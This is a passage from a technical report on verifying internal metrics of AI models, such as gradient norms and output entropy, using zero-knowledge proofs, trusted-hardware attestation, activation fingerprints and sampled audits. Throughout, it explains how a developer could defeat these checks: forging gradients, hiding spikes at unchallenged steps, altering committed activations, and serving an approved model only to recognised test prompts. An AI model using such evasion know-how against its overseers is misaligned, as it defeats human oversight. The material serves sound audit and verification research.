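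The method is limited by the gap between Δ₀ and Δ, which can grow exponentially with the number of layers. A sum of squares over OPEN-1B's weights takes 32 layers, one for squaring and 31 for adding in pairs. Ignoring constant factors, the formula of Das and colleagues requires an honest answer accurate to roughly 17,000 binary digits, while graphics processors mostly train with 16 or 32. Their result therefore does not currently apply to an ordinary training run, though the gap may shrink, because they prove that this much precision is enough but not that it is necessary.

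### Limits enforced throughout a run

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' June 2026 blueprint for verifying models with hundreds of billions of weights proves the floating-point operations as the graphics processor performed them, but only at some steps and for a sample of the numbers. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it on ordinary hardware and passes the intermediate values to a proof program. The program checks them against the hashes from the original run and then recomputes some entries of each matrix product, using about 90 equations for every multiplication and addition. With 4,605 random entries per product, the probability of missing an error that affects at least 1% of the product's entries is about 10⁻²⁰.

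The estimates are for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and a training budget of $100 million:

| Item | Estimated cost | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million | 1.6–8.2% |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million | 0.5–1.5% |
| About 10,600 challenges, ten of them covering a full step | $326,000 | 0.33% |

The total is 2–10%. Only the range for repeatability comes from measurements, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made on a 7-billion-weight model with eight graphics processors. The figures for proving depend on an assumed speed and an estimated number of equations, and that estimate could be off by a factor of almost two. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost about $14,000.

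The part of the blueprint closest to a certified bound is a running limit. Before training, the developer commits to a maximum, such as a total number of arithmetic operations. Each step proof then carries a counter,

F(t) = F(t − 1) + operations in step t,

and includes the condition that F(t) is at most the maximum. This adds fewer than 100 equations to a proof with about 2.6 × 10¹³. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, use similar counters for data quotas.

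Total compute suits this method because the auditor can calculate it from the specification without seeing any step. If the committed design uses 3 × 10²⁰ operations per step, the counter must read 3 × 10²⁵ after 100,000 steps. The auditor needs to establish only that the specification is accurate and that no steps are missing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the proofs needed to check a compute limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

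They add that the pattern works for any declared quantity that never decreases. The largest gradient norm so far is such a quantity:

M(t) = the larger of M(t − 1) and ‖g(t)‖, with M(t) ≤ L.

The equations are just as simple, but the specification doesn't determine ‖g(t)‖, which depends on the weights and the batch at that step. If the developer hid a spike at a step that nobody challenged, every later proof would still pass with the false maximum, just as in replay. A guarantee for the whole run therefore needs a proof at every step. At $14,000 each, 100,000 proofs would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training.

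Even that would not be enough, because each proof covers only a sample of the entries. Sampling catches errors that affect many entries, but it could easily miss a single very large entry, which can determine a norm. Hundreds of the matrices in Llama 3.1 405B have about 872 million entries each, so 4,605 random checks of one such matrix would have about a 1 in 190,000 chance of including a particular entry. An exact sum of squares over all 405 billion gradient entries, at 90 equations each, would take about 3.6 × 10¹³ equations, more than the rest of the step proof, and would still rely on gradient entries that nobody had checked individually.

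The practical version is to log the norm at every step and prove it at a random sample of steps. This is as likely as replay to catch a violation, so it would catch a limit broken for 1% of the run but would probably miss a single spike. Unlike replay, it doesn't require an auditor or committee to see the data or the weights.

Entropy limits on a saved model are more practical to prove. By the blueprint's estimates, the entropy formula for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens takes about 55 million equations per text position, or about a minute on one graphics processor. This excludes the proof that the scores came from the model.

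#### What is missing from the blueprint

Nobody has built the system. Its designers estimate that a working demonstration would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. They consider the backward pass the riskiest, because nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in native floating point. Their first target is only a million weights, and they say that failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. The paper's original title said that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training "is possible", but Xia and colleagues cite the paper under a more cautious title, *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*.

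Exact repeatability could also slow training more than the table suggests. The measured slowdown rose from 1.6% to 8.2% as the training texts grew from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, because the repeatable version of the attention layers' backward pass gets slower with length. When developers split single layers across several processors, combining the results repeatably reduces communication speed by 64–89%. The designers propose writing custom software to address this slowdown.

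The blueprint covers only the first, largest stage of training and only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, so it can't be used to prove that router entropy or policy entropy stayed within a limit.

Hardware faults would complicate a proof of every step, even if such a proof were feasible. Graphics processors occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such events in a run of this size, and a single event looks the same as deliberate tampering. A flipped bit in an exponent can make a number many orders of magnitude larger and cause a gradient spike. It can also leave an honest developer unable to prove the step, because a rerun without the fault gives a different result. Rules for a certificate that covers every step would therefore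 have to let the developer return to the last good state and repeat the step, provided the restart is logged.

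## Measuring inside trusted hardware

Proving every gradient norm in a large run would take many times more computation than the training itself. Trusted hardware requires much less, because the verifier accepts a chip's signature in place of a mathematical proof. The chip prevents the machine's owner from reading or altering a program's memory, and signs a statement of which program ran. If that program measures the gradient norm, the signature can cover the norm too. But the verifier has to trust the company that made the chip.

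### How attestation works

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the private key can sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Attestation uses such a pair as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into the chip, where ordinary software can't read it, and certifies the matching public key.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software that it loads and keeps the hashes in protected registers.
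3. Someone outside sends a random number, so that the developer can't pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the hashes, the random number and any data the program adds, such as a result.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those of an approved version of the program.

If a developer adds one line that halves every recorded norm, the program's hash no longer matches the approved one.

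Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the report has to cover those too. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. An isolated virtual machine on the Intel chip obtains a signed token from the H100 that confirms the H100's configuration, and includes the token in its own report. The system also works for an auditor who arrives a year later and can't send a random number during the run. Another party requests the signed report at the time, keeps it and passes it to verifiers afterwards.

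### Adding a metric

To certify a gradient norm, the developer would run an approved program that reads the gradient at every step, computes the norm by the agreed formula and compares it with the limit. The program would then sign the step number, the norm and the result of the comparison.

Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) built *Laminator*, the first general system for signing measurements of a model in this way, to make model cards trustworthy. A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model's training and test scores, and readers normally have to take it on trust. A Python script called a measurer runs in an isolated area of an Intel processor. It hashes the model and the data, computes a property such as accuracy, and has the chip sign the result. The verifier keeps a list of approved measurers and the claims each one may be used to certify, so a script approved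 for accuracy can't certify anything about the training data.

Duddu and colleagues tested six networks with 12,000 to 15 million weights. Hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to training time and 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. These percentages don't include any slowdown from isolation, because the baseline also ran inside the isolated area, without a graphics processor. Training a network with 2 million weights on 37,500 film reviews took 59 hours there.

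Each hardware signature took about 30 milliseconds, which is long compared with a single prediction by a small network. Duddu and colleagues therefore also tried having the program create its own key at the start. The chip attests that key once, and the program then signs each result with it in at most 5 milliseconds. Signing a metric at each of 100,000 steps would take about 50 minutes with hardware signatures and at most about 8 minutes with the program's key, both negligible in a run that lasts weeks.

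Laminator attests properties such as accuracy and the make-up of a dataset, but leaves runtime properties to future work. According to the paper, it can attest anything a Python script can compute, so a developer could add a gradient norm by writing a new measurer and placing it inside the training loop.

PAL\*M extends the approach to language models and covers training, fine-tuning, the rounding of weights before deployment, and chat sessions. Its main addition handles datasets too large for protected memory. These stay on an ordinary disk, and the program reads their records in random order. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes so that their order doesn't matter, as in a sum. The measurements added less than 11% to the time for common operations.

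### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature is evidence that this program on this chip produced this number from the data it received, but not that the data were correct. Allen and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can guarantee which website the report came from, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a program can correctly compute the norm of the vector it receives even if that vector isn't the gradient.

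#### Whether the program saw the real gradient

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to a working hardware-checked gradient limit. Like VeriDP, its system is meant to show that a developer trained with differential privacy. Ordinary graphics processors compute a gradient for each example, clip its norm to at most C and average the results. A program inside a trusted central processor holds the weights, adds the noise and updates the model. At every step, it also checks that the norm of the average is at most C, with an allowance of 0.01% for rounding.

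That check can't distinguish a real gradient from a forged one. A developer could train a second model without privacy protection and submit vectors that pull the official model toward it, and each vector would pass as long as its norm was at most C. The trusted program therefore picks training steps at random, keeps the choice hidden from the graphics processors, and recomputes the gradients for those steps itself.

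Ge and colleagues tested such forgeries on six tasks. With 50 forged steps, the model's score rose by less than one point on five tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth, so they treat fewer than 50 forged steps as tolerable. That threshold is reasonable if the concern is a developer who cheats to get a better model, but not if a limit must hold at every step.

The forged vectors in these tests had norms equal to C, while the largest average norm that Ge and colleagues measured for honest vectors on their language tasks was 0.65 times C. A limit of 0.7 times C would therefore have exposed the forgeries on those tasks, although a forger who knew the limit could have submitted shorter vectors.

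Their system also handles rounding differences better than a fixed tolerance. The program adds the discrepancy from each recomputed step to a running total and stops the run if the total exceeds a budget. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the budget is 0.5. An honest developer whose discrepancies are around 0.0001 could pass about 5,000 checks, but one who always cheats by just under 0.01 would exceed the budget after about 50.

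If the graphics processors are trusted hardware too, the gradient can stay inside protected hardware from the time they compute it until the metric script measures it. The verifier must then approve all the training code, not just the metric script, because an unapproved training script could still give the metric script a made-up vector instead of the real gradient.

#### Whether every machine was covered

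Each report covers one machine and the processors attached to it, but large runs use many machines. If each machine holds the gradient for some layers, a single machine without attestation could send 0.1 when its part of the norm is 40, and the others would sign a global norm that is far too low. To prevent this, the approved program could accept messages only over encrypted connections from machines whose reports it has checked. The certificate would also have to list the machines.

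A developer could also switch off the machines after a bad step, restart from earlier weights and withhold the signatures from the abandoned branch. The signed metrics therefore still need to be linked in a hash chain that the developer regularly deposits with an outsider.

#### Whether the metric code was right

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it works. Duddu and colleagues say that attesting a training run with differential privacy confirms that the developer used the method, but not that the implementation was correct. If an approved program mistakenly measures the norm after clipping, it will sign values no higher than the ceiling, and every signature will be valid. Attestation also wouldn't have caught the bug that disabled Ma and colleagues' overfitting watchdog. Somebody has to read the source code, test it on known cases and confirm that it compiles to the approved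 hash. A verifier who can't do this is relying on whoever approved the program.

### Fields's three layers

Fields proposes to combine attestation and signed metrics with occasional deeper checks:

| Layer | Content | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform attestation | Signed report on the chip, firmware and software | At start-up and after changes |
| Signed metrics | The five proposed metrics, signed and linked in a hash chain | From every step to every 1,000 steps |
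| Audits | Test scores, bias measures and some zero-knowledge proofs | For example monthly, or after a breach |

A Merkle tree joins the three, and the trusted hardware signs its root.

The first layer is a commercial product, and according to Fields, Microsoft and Google were renting out protected machines with a single H100 each in early 2026. Parts of the third layer exist separately, including proofs that a language model with 13 billion weights computed an answer correctly. Fields also describes two tools for recording a model's origins. Atlas, an Intel prototype, signs hashes of datasets and models and adds less than 8% to training time. AICert links the inputs of a fine-tuning run to the resulting weights.

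The second layer, the one that matters for internal metrics, is the least developed. Ge and colleagues' norm check is a working example for one metric, applied to a clipped average. Fields says that no system combined the three layers for large models in early 2026.

Fields acknowledges that, for the first layer, a genuine machine running a poisoned model still produces a valid report. The claim that the second layer proves the model's internal dynamics stayed within bounds is too strong, because the signatures establish only what the approved program computed from the data it received.

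### What protection costs

Fields reports that trusted hardware reduces inference throughput on a single processor by under 7%, citing a 2024 benchmark by Zhu and colleagues on Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100. Throughput fell by 6.85% for a model with 8 billion weights and hardly at all for one with 70 billion. Larger models spend more of their time on calculations inside the processor, which protection barely slows.

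For training, Fields cites an average eightfold slowdown on four processors. The original study is Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*. They found that a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. The processors must average their gradients at every step, and they encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. With n processors and k rounds of averaging, each processor performs

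4 · k · (n − 1)

encryption and authentication operations per step. GPT-2 XL used 142 rounds, which makes 1,704 operations on four processors. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces cut the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about threefold.

Lee and colleagues got these numbers by running their own encryption software on the graphics processors, because Nvidia had not released the drivers needed for real protected training on several processors. They checked the software against a real protected H100, and the running times for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But a single processor has no gradients to exchange, so the comparison hardly tested the exchange, which caused most of the slowdown. The eightfold figure is best read as an estimate of how much encryption in software would slow training.

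Better measurements are available for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs run with and without protection on one machine with eight B200 processors. The table gives the throughput lost in inference and the extra time per training step. The models differ between rows.

| Workload | Processors | Cost of protection |
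|---|---|---|
| Inference, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference, adapted software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less, at worst 6.5% |
| Inference, adapted software | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Inference, adapted software | 8 | About 3% |
| Training, 16-bit arithmetic | 8 | 11–13% |
| Training, 8-bit arithmetic | 8 | 24% |

The figures for four and eight processors are for long answers. With 256-token answers, the overhead on eight processors rose to about 14%.

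Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in reporting small slowdowns. They do report and explain the bad results with standard software, though. Normally, the graphics processor starts on the next token while the previous one is still being copied to the central processor. Protected mode forces it to wait for the copy to finish. Copying out an internal metric at every token could cause the same delay, so a program that measures one should probably keep the values on the graphics processor and copy them in batches. Protected mode also disables Nvidia's detailed profiling tools, so the metric code has to be part of the training or inference program.

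Fields estimated an overhead of about 1% for pre-training on Blackwell, based on Nvidia's documents and benchmark runs without protection, and warned that independent tests were still missing. The measured overhead is more than ten times as high, although for smaller models than the one in the estimate. Fields also wrote that Blackwell had eliminated the slow intermediate buffers between the CPU and GPU, but Asad and Grunseid found that they were still in use.

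Even so, an overhead of 11–13% is modest. In March 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See* called training large models entirely inside trusted hardware impractical, which is why AFTUNE only recomputes samples there. That judgement now looks out of date for models that fit on one Blackwell machine, since one of the training tests used a language model with 41 billion weights. The norm calculation and the signature would add little time. At Laminator's speed, a hardware signature would take about 0.2% of that model's 15.8-second training step.

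Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines, so the same overhead may not apply to a run on thousands of processors. In training across machines, protection prevents network cards from exchanging data directly with the graphics processors' memory. The data have to pass through the central processors at both ends instead, which is likely to be slower.

Developers with older equipment can use Ge and colleagues' method, which needs trusted hardware only in the central processor. It added 4.4–14.9% to the time for fine-tuning language models with differential privacy, whereas running everything inside the central processor took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The method is faster because it recomputes only some of the steps.

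### Trusting the chip makers

An auditor who accepts these reports trusts Intel or AMD for the central processor and Nvidia for the graphics processor. These companies certify the keys, write the firmware and publish the hashes of genuine versions. A government that distrusts them would have little reason to accept their signatures. Fields describes a joint check in which Intel's online service examines the central processor's report and forwards the rest to Nvidia's. If either service fails, developers can't start new protected jobs that depend on the check, and a long delay can make the random number expire. In early 2026, no standard method for joint attestation worked across manufacturers.

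Researchers have also shown that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protection and produce false reports that pass verification. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks, and Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude them. Excluding them is reasonable when a customer rents a machine and worries about other tenants or malicious software, but much less so when the developer under examination owns the data centre. The evidence is stronger if an independent company houses the machines and controls access to them.

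If platform attestation failed, the signed metrics would not remain an independent check, contrary to what Fields argues. The key that signs them can be trusted only if the attestation can. A developer who could forge attestations could sign any series of gradient norms, including one with every spike removed.

For many commercial models, trusted hardware may still be the best option. It can cover every step with tolerable overhead, without showing the auditor the weights or the data. To depend less on the manufacturer, the auditor could have a random sample of steps recomputed on other hardware, or compare the signed log with an independent record of network traffic. The recomputation would probably still miss a single spike concealed with forged signatures.

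## Checking a deployed model when it answers

Once a developer releases a model, the claim to check is usually about one answer or a period of service, for example "no answer in March had an average output entropy above 3 bits per token". Without gradients, the available metrics come from the input or the forward pass. They include output entropy, activation statistics, the distance between a user's input and a set of reference inputs, and the readings of probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the products. With activations of 2, −1 and 3 and probe weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, its reading is 1.5. A high reading might mean that the user is asking for help with a weapon.

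Engineers monitor such numbers because they rarely know the right answer to a live request. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend using measures of uncertainty and of unfamiliar input as proxies for accuracy. A monitor compares each measure with an acceptable range and can trigger a fallback. The researchers add that nobody yet fully understands how widely these proxies work.

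Ordinary service logs don't contain internal metrics. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log requests by default, and a customer who turns logging on gets metadata and the text of the prompts and answers. Such a log doesn't prove which weights produced an answer.

### What the evidence has to connect

To verify the entropy of one answer, an auditor has to connect the approved weights, the user's input, the activations, the reported entropy and the answer the user received. A developer can cheat at any of these points, for example by running a cheaper model, truncating a long prompt or reporting 2.1 bits when the model's entropy was 3.4.

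Checking a model's internal metrics can miss a fault in how its answer is produced. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the service from picking the most likely tokens, which led to syntax errors in code and stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. The fault was in the step that picks a token from the model's probabilities, so it would not have changed the entropy of those probabilities at that step.

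Checking an answer takes far less work than replaying training, because it doesn't depend on a long history. An auditor with the weights, the text and the settings can run the prompt and the finished answer through the network together. Karvonen and colleagues note that this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer. The same pass also produces the activations, the probe readings and the entropy at every position.

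Mixture-of-experts models can be an exception. Their experts have limited capacity, so which experts process a user's tokens can depend on what other requests the server is handling. An auditor might therefore need other users' requests too in order to reproduce the router's behaviour exactly.

### Activation fingerprints

An activation fingerprint is a short summary of the activations that a provider sends with each answer. Unlike a hash, it changes only slightly when the activations change slightly, so it tolerates rounding. Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, works like this:

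1. The provider and the verifier use a shared random seed to generate a few directions in the space of activations.
2. For each token, the provider records how far the activation lies along each direction.
3. The verifier later runs the approved model on the same text and computes the same numbers.
4. If the distance between the two sets is above a threshold, the answer fails. The threshold comes from honest runs on trusted machines.

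For an activation of (3, 4) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the fingerprint is 5. If a version of the model that uses less compute produced (3.1, 4.2) instead, the fingerprint would be 5.22.

A simple probe's reading is also a projection, onto a direction the parties chose for its meaning. A developer can therefore record it as one more number per token, and the verifier can check it the same way. The verifier also gets entropy, which isn't a projection, from the same forward pass.

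Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. At false-alarm rates of up to 1%, two tokens were enough to distinguish a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. A subtler shortcut, storing attention data in 8 bits, took up to 20 tokens to detect on the noisiest model. When the provider and verifier used different graphics processors, the fingerprint needed 7.25 bytes per token for this test, while an earlier method, TOPLOC, needed 32.

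These results apply to changes that affect every token. Ordinary rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can hide a deliberate change to a single answer, so a fingerprint is good evidence about which model a service generally runs, but weaker evidence about one disputed answer.

A matching fingerprint also doesn't show that the model wrote the text. A provider could write anything, run the approved model over it and record genuine fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this would save the provider no money, since it has to run the approved model anyway. But a developer might still do it to hide how a different model behaves.

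The other method, Token-DiFR, checks which tokens the model chose. The provider and verifier share the random seed for sampling. The software uses this seed to generate noise, adds it to every token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose two tokens score 2.0 and 1.5, and the noise is 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model should pick the second token. A provider who reports the first is off by 0.3. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights. The only extra data the provider has to store is the seed and settings.

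Token-DiFR did not always detect small changes when the verifier had to accept several kinds of hardware. On one model, its standard score could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0, although a score that gave more weight to rare large differences could. This matters for an entropy limit because a higher temperature raises the entropy.

The record of each answer should therefore list the hardware and software that produced it. In *DiFR*'s tests, switching from one honest software package to another changed the output about as much as the 8-bit shortcut did. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that such differences are distinctive enough to identify the inference software, attention routine and hardware from prompts and answers alone.

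### Committing to everything and checking a little

Fingerprints require a verifier who can run the model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, remove that requirement with a protocol published in March 2026:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the approved weights.
2. For each answer, the developer commits to all the activations.
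3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects an output neuron, then one of the neurons that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
4. At each neuron on this path, the developer reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the connecting weights, and the verifier checks the arithmetic.

If a neuron receives activations of 1 and 2 through weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the weighted sum has to be 1.0. The check follows a whole path because two models often differ mainly in their later layers, and checking one random neuron would often miss the difference.

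For Llama-2-7B, committing to the activations took 5.8 milliseconds, the proof was about 3.4 MB and checking it took 12 milliseconds. On the same machine, a full cryptographic proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Each lightweight proof reveals some weights and activations, so a developer who keeps a model secret might not want to use the method often.

This faster protocol gives a much weaker guarantee. Its security argument covers a provider who runs a different model and submits that model's real activations. In tests with 25 texts, the protocol could distinguish the chat version of Llama-2-7B from the base version. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge activations and failed in about 3.5 million path checks. But they acknowledge that if a forger changes one neuron in a layer of N, one path has at most a 1 in N chance of catching the change.

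Entropy is especially easy to falsify this way. If an answer's entropy is too high at some position, the developer can change one number in the committed activations, raising one token's score until that token has nearly all the probability and the entropy falls almost to zero. With OPEN-1B's vocabulary, a random path has a 1 in 128,256 chance of starting at that number. A verifier who uses the protocol for an entropy limit should therefore check the whole output layer every time.

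The system in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) always checks the output layer. It divides the forward pass into chunks, commits to the activations at every boundary, and proves the first chunk, the last chunk and a random selection of the others. For Llama-2-70B, it proved 5 of 163 chunks in 21 minutes, and a verifier without the weights could check the proof in 46 seconds. Only 3 of the 161 chunks between the first and last are selected, so if one of them is false, the chance of selecting it is 1.9%. A 95% chance of finding the same fault would require 160 independent audits.

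As in replay, the random selection has to come from outside the developer's control. If the software derives it from the commitment alone, a cheating developer can keep trying new commitments until the selection misses the false chunk. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds in Lim and Yong's test on GPT-2.

### Proving the whole forward pass

A full proof leaves no such gaps, but it takes much longer to produce. In their November 2026 survey, Xia and colleagues give a published time of under 15 minutes for zkLLM to prove a 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights. When they ran zkLLM's public code themselves, one layer of a 7-billion-weight model took 47.8 seconds, or about 25 minutes for the whole model. They also list speeds for much smaller models from *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which reports 174 tokens a minute for a model with 124 million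 weights and 86 for one with 270 million. *DeepProve* also reports reaching 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the work among several machines.

Two systems from the same month are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. It reached about 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves 4,096 tokens of a model with 32 billion weights in 92.5 seconds.

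| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second, one graphics processor | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 110 | 19 MB | Yes |

The graphics processors differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as answering for Sable, and about 72 to 94 times as long for FlashProve when compared with answering on standard software.

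Both new systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, and its answers differ from those of the usual version. Sable's most likely token differed from the original model's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another, according to Solberg. Even at 6.8%, if the mismatches were independent, an answer of 100 tokens would match throughout less than once in 1,000 times. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary answers matched FlashProve's version at every token. A developer using these proofs therefore has to serve the whole-number version, and the entropy limit has to apply to that version.

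FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, and by default it proves only one generated token per request. It can check every token of an answer, but only against a looser standard than being the most likely token. Solberg's proof covers every generated token and any random sampling from an agreed seed.

Neither system currently reports entropy. Adding it to Solberg's should take little extra work, because the proof already has to handle the token probabilities to check the sampling.

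### A million answers a day

Suppose a service answers a million prompts a day, and each prompt and each reply is 500 tokens long. The developer claims that no reply averages more than 3 bits of output entropy per token at the temperature the service uses. The table shows what the developer could log for every reply.

| Logged item | Size per answer | Size per day |
|---|---|---|
| Average entropy | 4 bytes | 4 MB |
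| Salted hash of the text, seed, settings and model version | 32 bytes | 32 MB |
| Entropy at every token of the reply | 1 kB | 1 GB |
| Activation fingerprint, 7.25 bytes per token | 3.6 kB | 3.6 GB |
| All activations from one layer of 4,096 neurons | 4.1 MB | 4.1 TB |

Everything except the full activations takes little storage. The developer can combine the day's entries in a Merkle tree and publish the root at midnight.

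The service can give each user a receipt with the entry's hash, which makes it harder to leave answers out of the tree. If the developer has signed the receipt, a user whose entry is missing can prove it. Billing records give the auditor a second count of the day's answers.

As with gradient norms, the auditor first compares every logged average with the limit and then reruns a random sample of answers to look for false entries. A sample of 3,000 would probably catch a developer who falsified 0.1% of the entries, but would probably miss one who falsified a single entry. Rerunning the sample means processing 3 million tokens, or 0.3% of the day's total.

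The auditor should pool the fingerprints from the 3,000 answers to check which model ran, and compare each logged entropy with the recomputed one, using a tolerance measured for entropy. If the auditor instead applied a fingerprint test with a 1% false-alarm rate to each answer separately, about 30 would fail even if the developer were honest.

If the auditor is not allowed to see the weights, the developer can provide proofs for the sampled answers instead. Solberg estimates that a proof would cost 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so 3,000 proofs a day would cost $192 and a million would cost $64,000. However, Solberg warns that the proofs would reveal a secret model's weights after about 20,000 uses, which a sample of 3,000 a day would reach within a week.

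FlashProve avoids that problem. At its reported speed, one H100 would take just under eight hours to prove 3,000 requests of 1,024 tokens, and proving all one million daily requests would keep about 108 H100s running continuously. Its commitment to the weights covers about 16 million requests, so the developer would have to replace the commitment about every 16 days. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design without this limit.

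### What privacy prevents the auditor from keeping

The prompts and answers in this example would take up only a few gigabytes a day, but they may contain medical details, business secrets or other people's names. Nobody can recompute the entropy without the text, and a hash of the text is not enough to do it.

One compromise is to keep the text only briefly. The developer publishes the day's root, an outside source of randomness then selects 3,000 answers, and the auditor checks those before the developer deletes all the text. The developer can keep the hashes, entropy values and check results. An auditor who arrives a year later can confirm that the checks took place and that the log hasn't changed, but can't check any more answers unless users kept their own copies.

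The remaining records may still reveal what a user wrote. Someone who has the weights can guess the text, run the guess through the model and check whether the fingerprint matches. The developer should therefore protect fingerprints and token-by-token entropy as carefully as the text, or delete them along with it. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend collecting logs continuously to improve the monitors, but they cite evidence that researchers may be able to identify patients from anonymised medical signals.

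The auditor doesn't have to read the sampled texts. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, trusted hardware reruns parts of the forward pass and reports to the client only whether they passed. A zero-knowledge proof could also take the prompt and answer as private inputs and show that they match their hash. FlashProve doesn't currently do this, because whoever checks its proof needs both texts. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds verification on methods that hide the prompt even from the provider, such as computing on encrypted data, but these methods slow the model down considerably.

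Alternatively, the auditor can send test prompts and avoid using users' data. This shows how the service responds to the auditor's prompts, but a developer who recognises the tests could use the approved model only for them. Test prompts should therefore look like ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts, and the auditor should still check some answers given to real users.

### Models that keep learning after release

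Some services continue to train a model while people use it, so a claim about one answer also depends on the training that produced the version that gave the answer. If the developer updates the weights every hour, the service uses 24 versions a day, and each logged answer needs the hash of the version that produced it. The auditor can look up that hash in the training record and check both the update and the answer.

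*Trusting What You Cannot See* uses the same kind of record to check fine-tuning and to check answers, and the weights from the checked fine-tuning become the reference for checking answers. The service also has to show that it loaded the new version at the time recorded in the log, since a valid update doesn't help if the server keeps running the old weights.

Frequent updates make some proofs impractical. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model's weights, so a developer who updates all the weights every half hour could not finish one commitment before the next update. It is more practical to prove that each version's output entropy on fixed prompts stays within a limit, because a proof like the one in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) needs only one forward pass per version. For a model with 13 billion weights, each proof would take 131 seconds, so proofs for 24 versions a day would take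 about 52 minutes.

The limits may also need to change as the model does, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitors at set intervals. But if the developer always recalibrates against the latest version, a slow change will never trigger an alarm. Suppose average entropy on fixed prompts starts at 2 bits and falls by 2% a week, and the limit allows a 5% change from the previous week. The model would pass every weekly check, but after a year its entropy would be 0.7 bits. As with output drift, the developer should keep the original reference, and an outsider should approve any change to the limit.

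Privacy is harder to protect when the model learns from its users. To replay an update, the auditor needs the exact batch, which may consist of private conversations. If the developer deletes one of those conversations at a user's request, nobody can replay the update. Before the deletion, either the auditor has to check the update or the developer has to prove that it was computed correctly.

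## What regulators and auditors can demand to see

Nearly every check on an internal metric requires something the developer holds, such as the log, the weights, the training data or a signed report. An outsider can get it only if the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to share it. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American rules require anyone to record gradient norms or entropy, or to keep them within a limit. Some regulators could demand such a log if it already exists.

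The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. In the table, "accepted" means a developer could submit the log as supporting evidence, and "irrelevant" means the rule is about something else.

| Rule | Log of gradient norms | Log of output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| EU event logs, high-risk systems | Irrelevant, unless the system keeps learning | Accepted |
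| EU technical documentation, high-risk systems | Accepted | Accepted |
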